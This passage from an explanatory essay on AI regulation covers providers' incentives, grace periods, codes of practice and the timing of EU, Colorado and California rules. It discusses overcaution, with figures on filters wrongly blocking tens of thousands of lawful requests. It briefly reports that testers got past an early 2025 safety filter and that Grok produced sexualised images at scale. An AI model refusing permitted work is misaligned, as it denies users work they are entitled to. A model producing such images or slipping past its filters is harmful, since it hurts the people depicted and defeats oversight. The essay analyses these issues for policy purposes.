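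A provider can have a financial incentive to block too much. In the earlier example of an image service with 10 million requests a day, removing the second check stopped 20 more prohibited requests a day but wrongly blocked 48,995 more lawful ones. If each false block costs the provider one cent in lost business, removing the check costs about €179,000 a year. The provider therefore saves money if removing the check lowers the annual risk of a €35 million fine by just over half a percentage point. This calculation leaves out the inconvenience to users whose lawful requests are blocked.

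Research on older internet rules suggests companies do behave this way. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom put a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli on the servers of ten internet providers, then complained under a false identity that it infringed copyright. The copyright had expired long before, but seven providers removed the text. The sample is small, and a company that hosts one customer's web page loses little by deleting it.

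An AI provider can lose business if it refuses too many ordinary requests. Anthropic, for example, had to rework an early filter for this reason. Such commercial pressure probably protects common requests, such as holiday photographs, better than rare or embarrassing ones, such as nude drawings for an anatomy book. The EU ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on either kind of request.

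Defenders of open-ended standards reply that a fixed technical rule would soon be out of date. Anthropic's filters support this view. Testers found a way past the early 2025 design, and Anthropic had a better one about a year later. A law that prescribed the 2025 design would have made providers keep a filter with a known weakness. California's user threshold was clear, but legislators abandoned it within two months of its taking effect.

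Fuller warned that false precision can do more damage than honest vagueness. An open standard seems better for the statute, provided that an authority explains it in guidance that it can revise more easily than the statute. The timing of that guidance is therefore especially important, and it was poor for the EU ban.

### What would make changes easier to follow?

A grace period should be long enough for the slowest change that the rule requires. New filters could take a few weeks, but a new model could take most of a year. If a rule requires both, legislators could set two deadlines, so that providers have to filter outputs within weeks and replace the model later.

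Each extra day that companies have to comply can allow more harm. At the rate a researcher measured for Grok in early January, about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, one more day means another 160,000 images. Crenshaw wants companies to have at least 12 months after Colorado's final rules, a grace period from enforcement, or staged dates with the most important duties first. Under the first option, a person rejected for a flat with the help of software would wait until about 2028 for the right to a human review. Colorado's legislators chose a milder concession. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to correct a violation, where correction is possible, before suing. This is reasonable for a missing notice, but a correction may come too late for someone who has already lost a flat.

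Codes of practice offer providers a recognised way to comply. The Commission considers its code on marking AI-generated content adequate, and Stephenson Harwood warns that companies which don't sign may face closer scrutiny. But under Recital 41 of the 2026 regulation, a provider that follows such a code is not legally presumed to comply. A stronger guarantee would give providers more certainty, but if the code didn't cover abusers' newer methods, victims would have less protection against a provider that had followed it. The AI Act's provisions on these codes cover marking and general-purpose models, so they don't help with the ban on intimate images.

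Legislators could also limit changes to fixed dates. The UK has used 6 April and 1 October for many new business regulations. A provider could then combine several updates and test them together, but a finished rule would wait three months on average, and up to six, if there were two dates a year. An exception for emergencies such as the Grok scandal would be sensible. Rules that start on the same date can still differ. California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day as Colorado's, but Zweifel-Keegan points out that California covers only systems that substantially replace human judgment, while Colorado also covers tools that assist it.

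Duties should differ for hosted and open-weight models, because a developer can't comply with an order to update copies on other people's computers. Recital 12 already reflects this difference for corrective measures. However, it leaves people harmed by those copies with less protection after release. To compensate, legislators could require more before release, such as cleaner training data and tests of how easily a user can remove the safeguards, although this wouldn't affect copies already in circulation.

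Early guidance is the best option for the people a rule protects, because it doesn't delay the rule. Officials would have to begin drafting while legislators were still negotiating, and some of the work would be wasted. Legislators can also make the deadline depend on when the guidance is published, but then a slow authority delays everyone's protection. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The European Parliament and Council fixed those two dates as the deadlines instead. Companies and job applicants now know when the rules begin, but if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to move the dates a second time.
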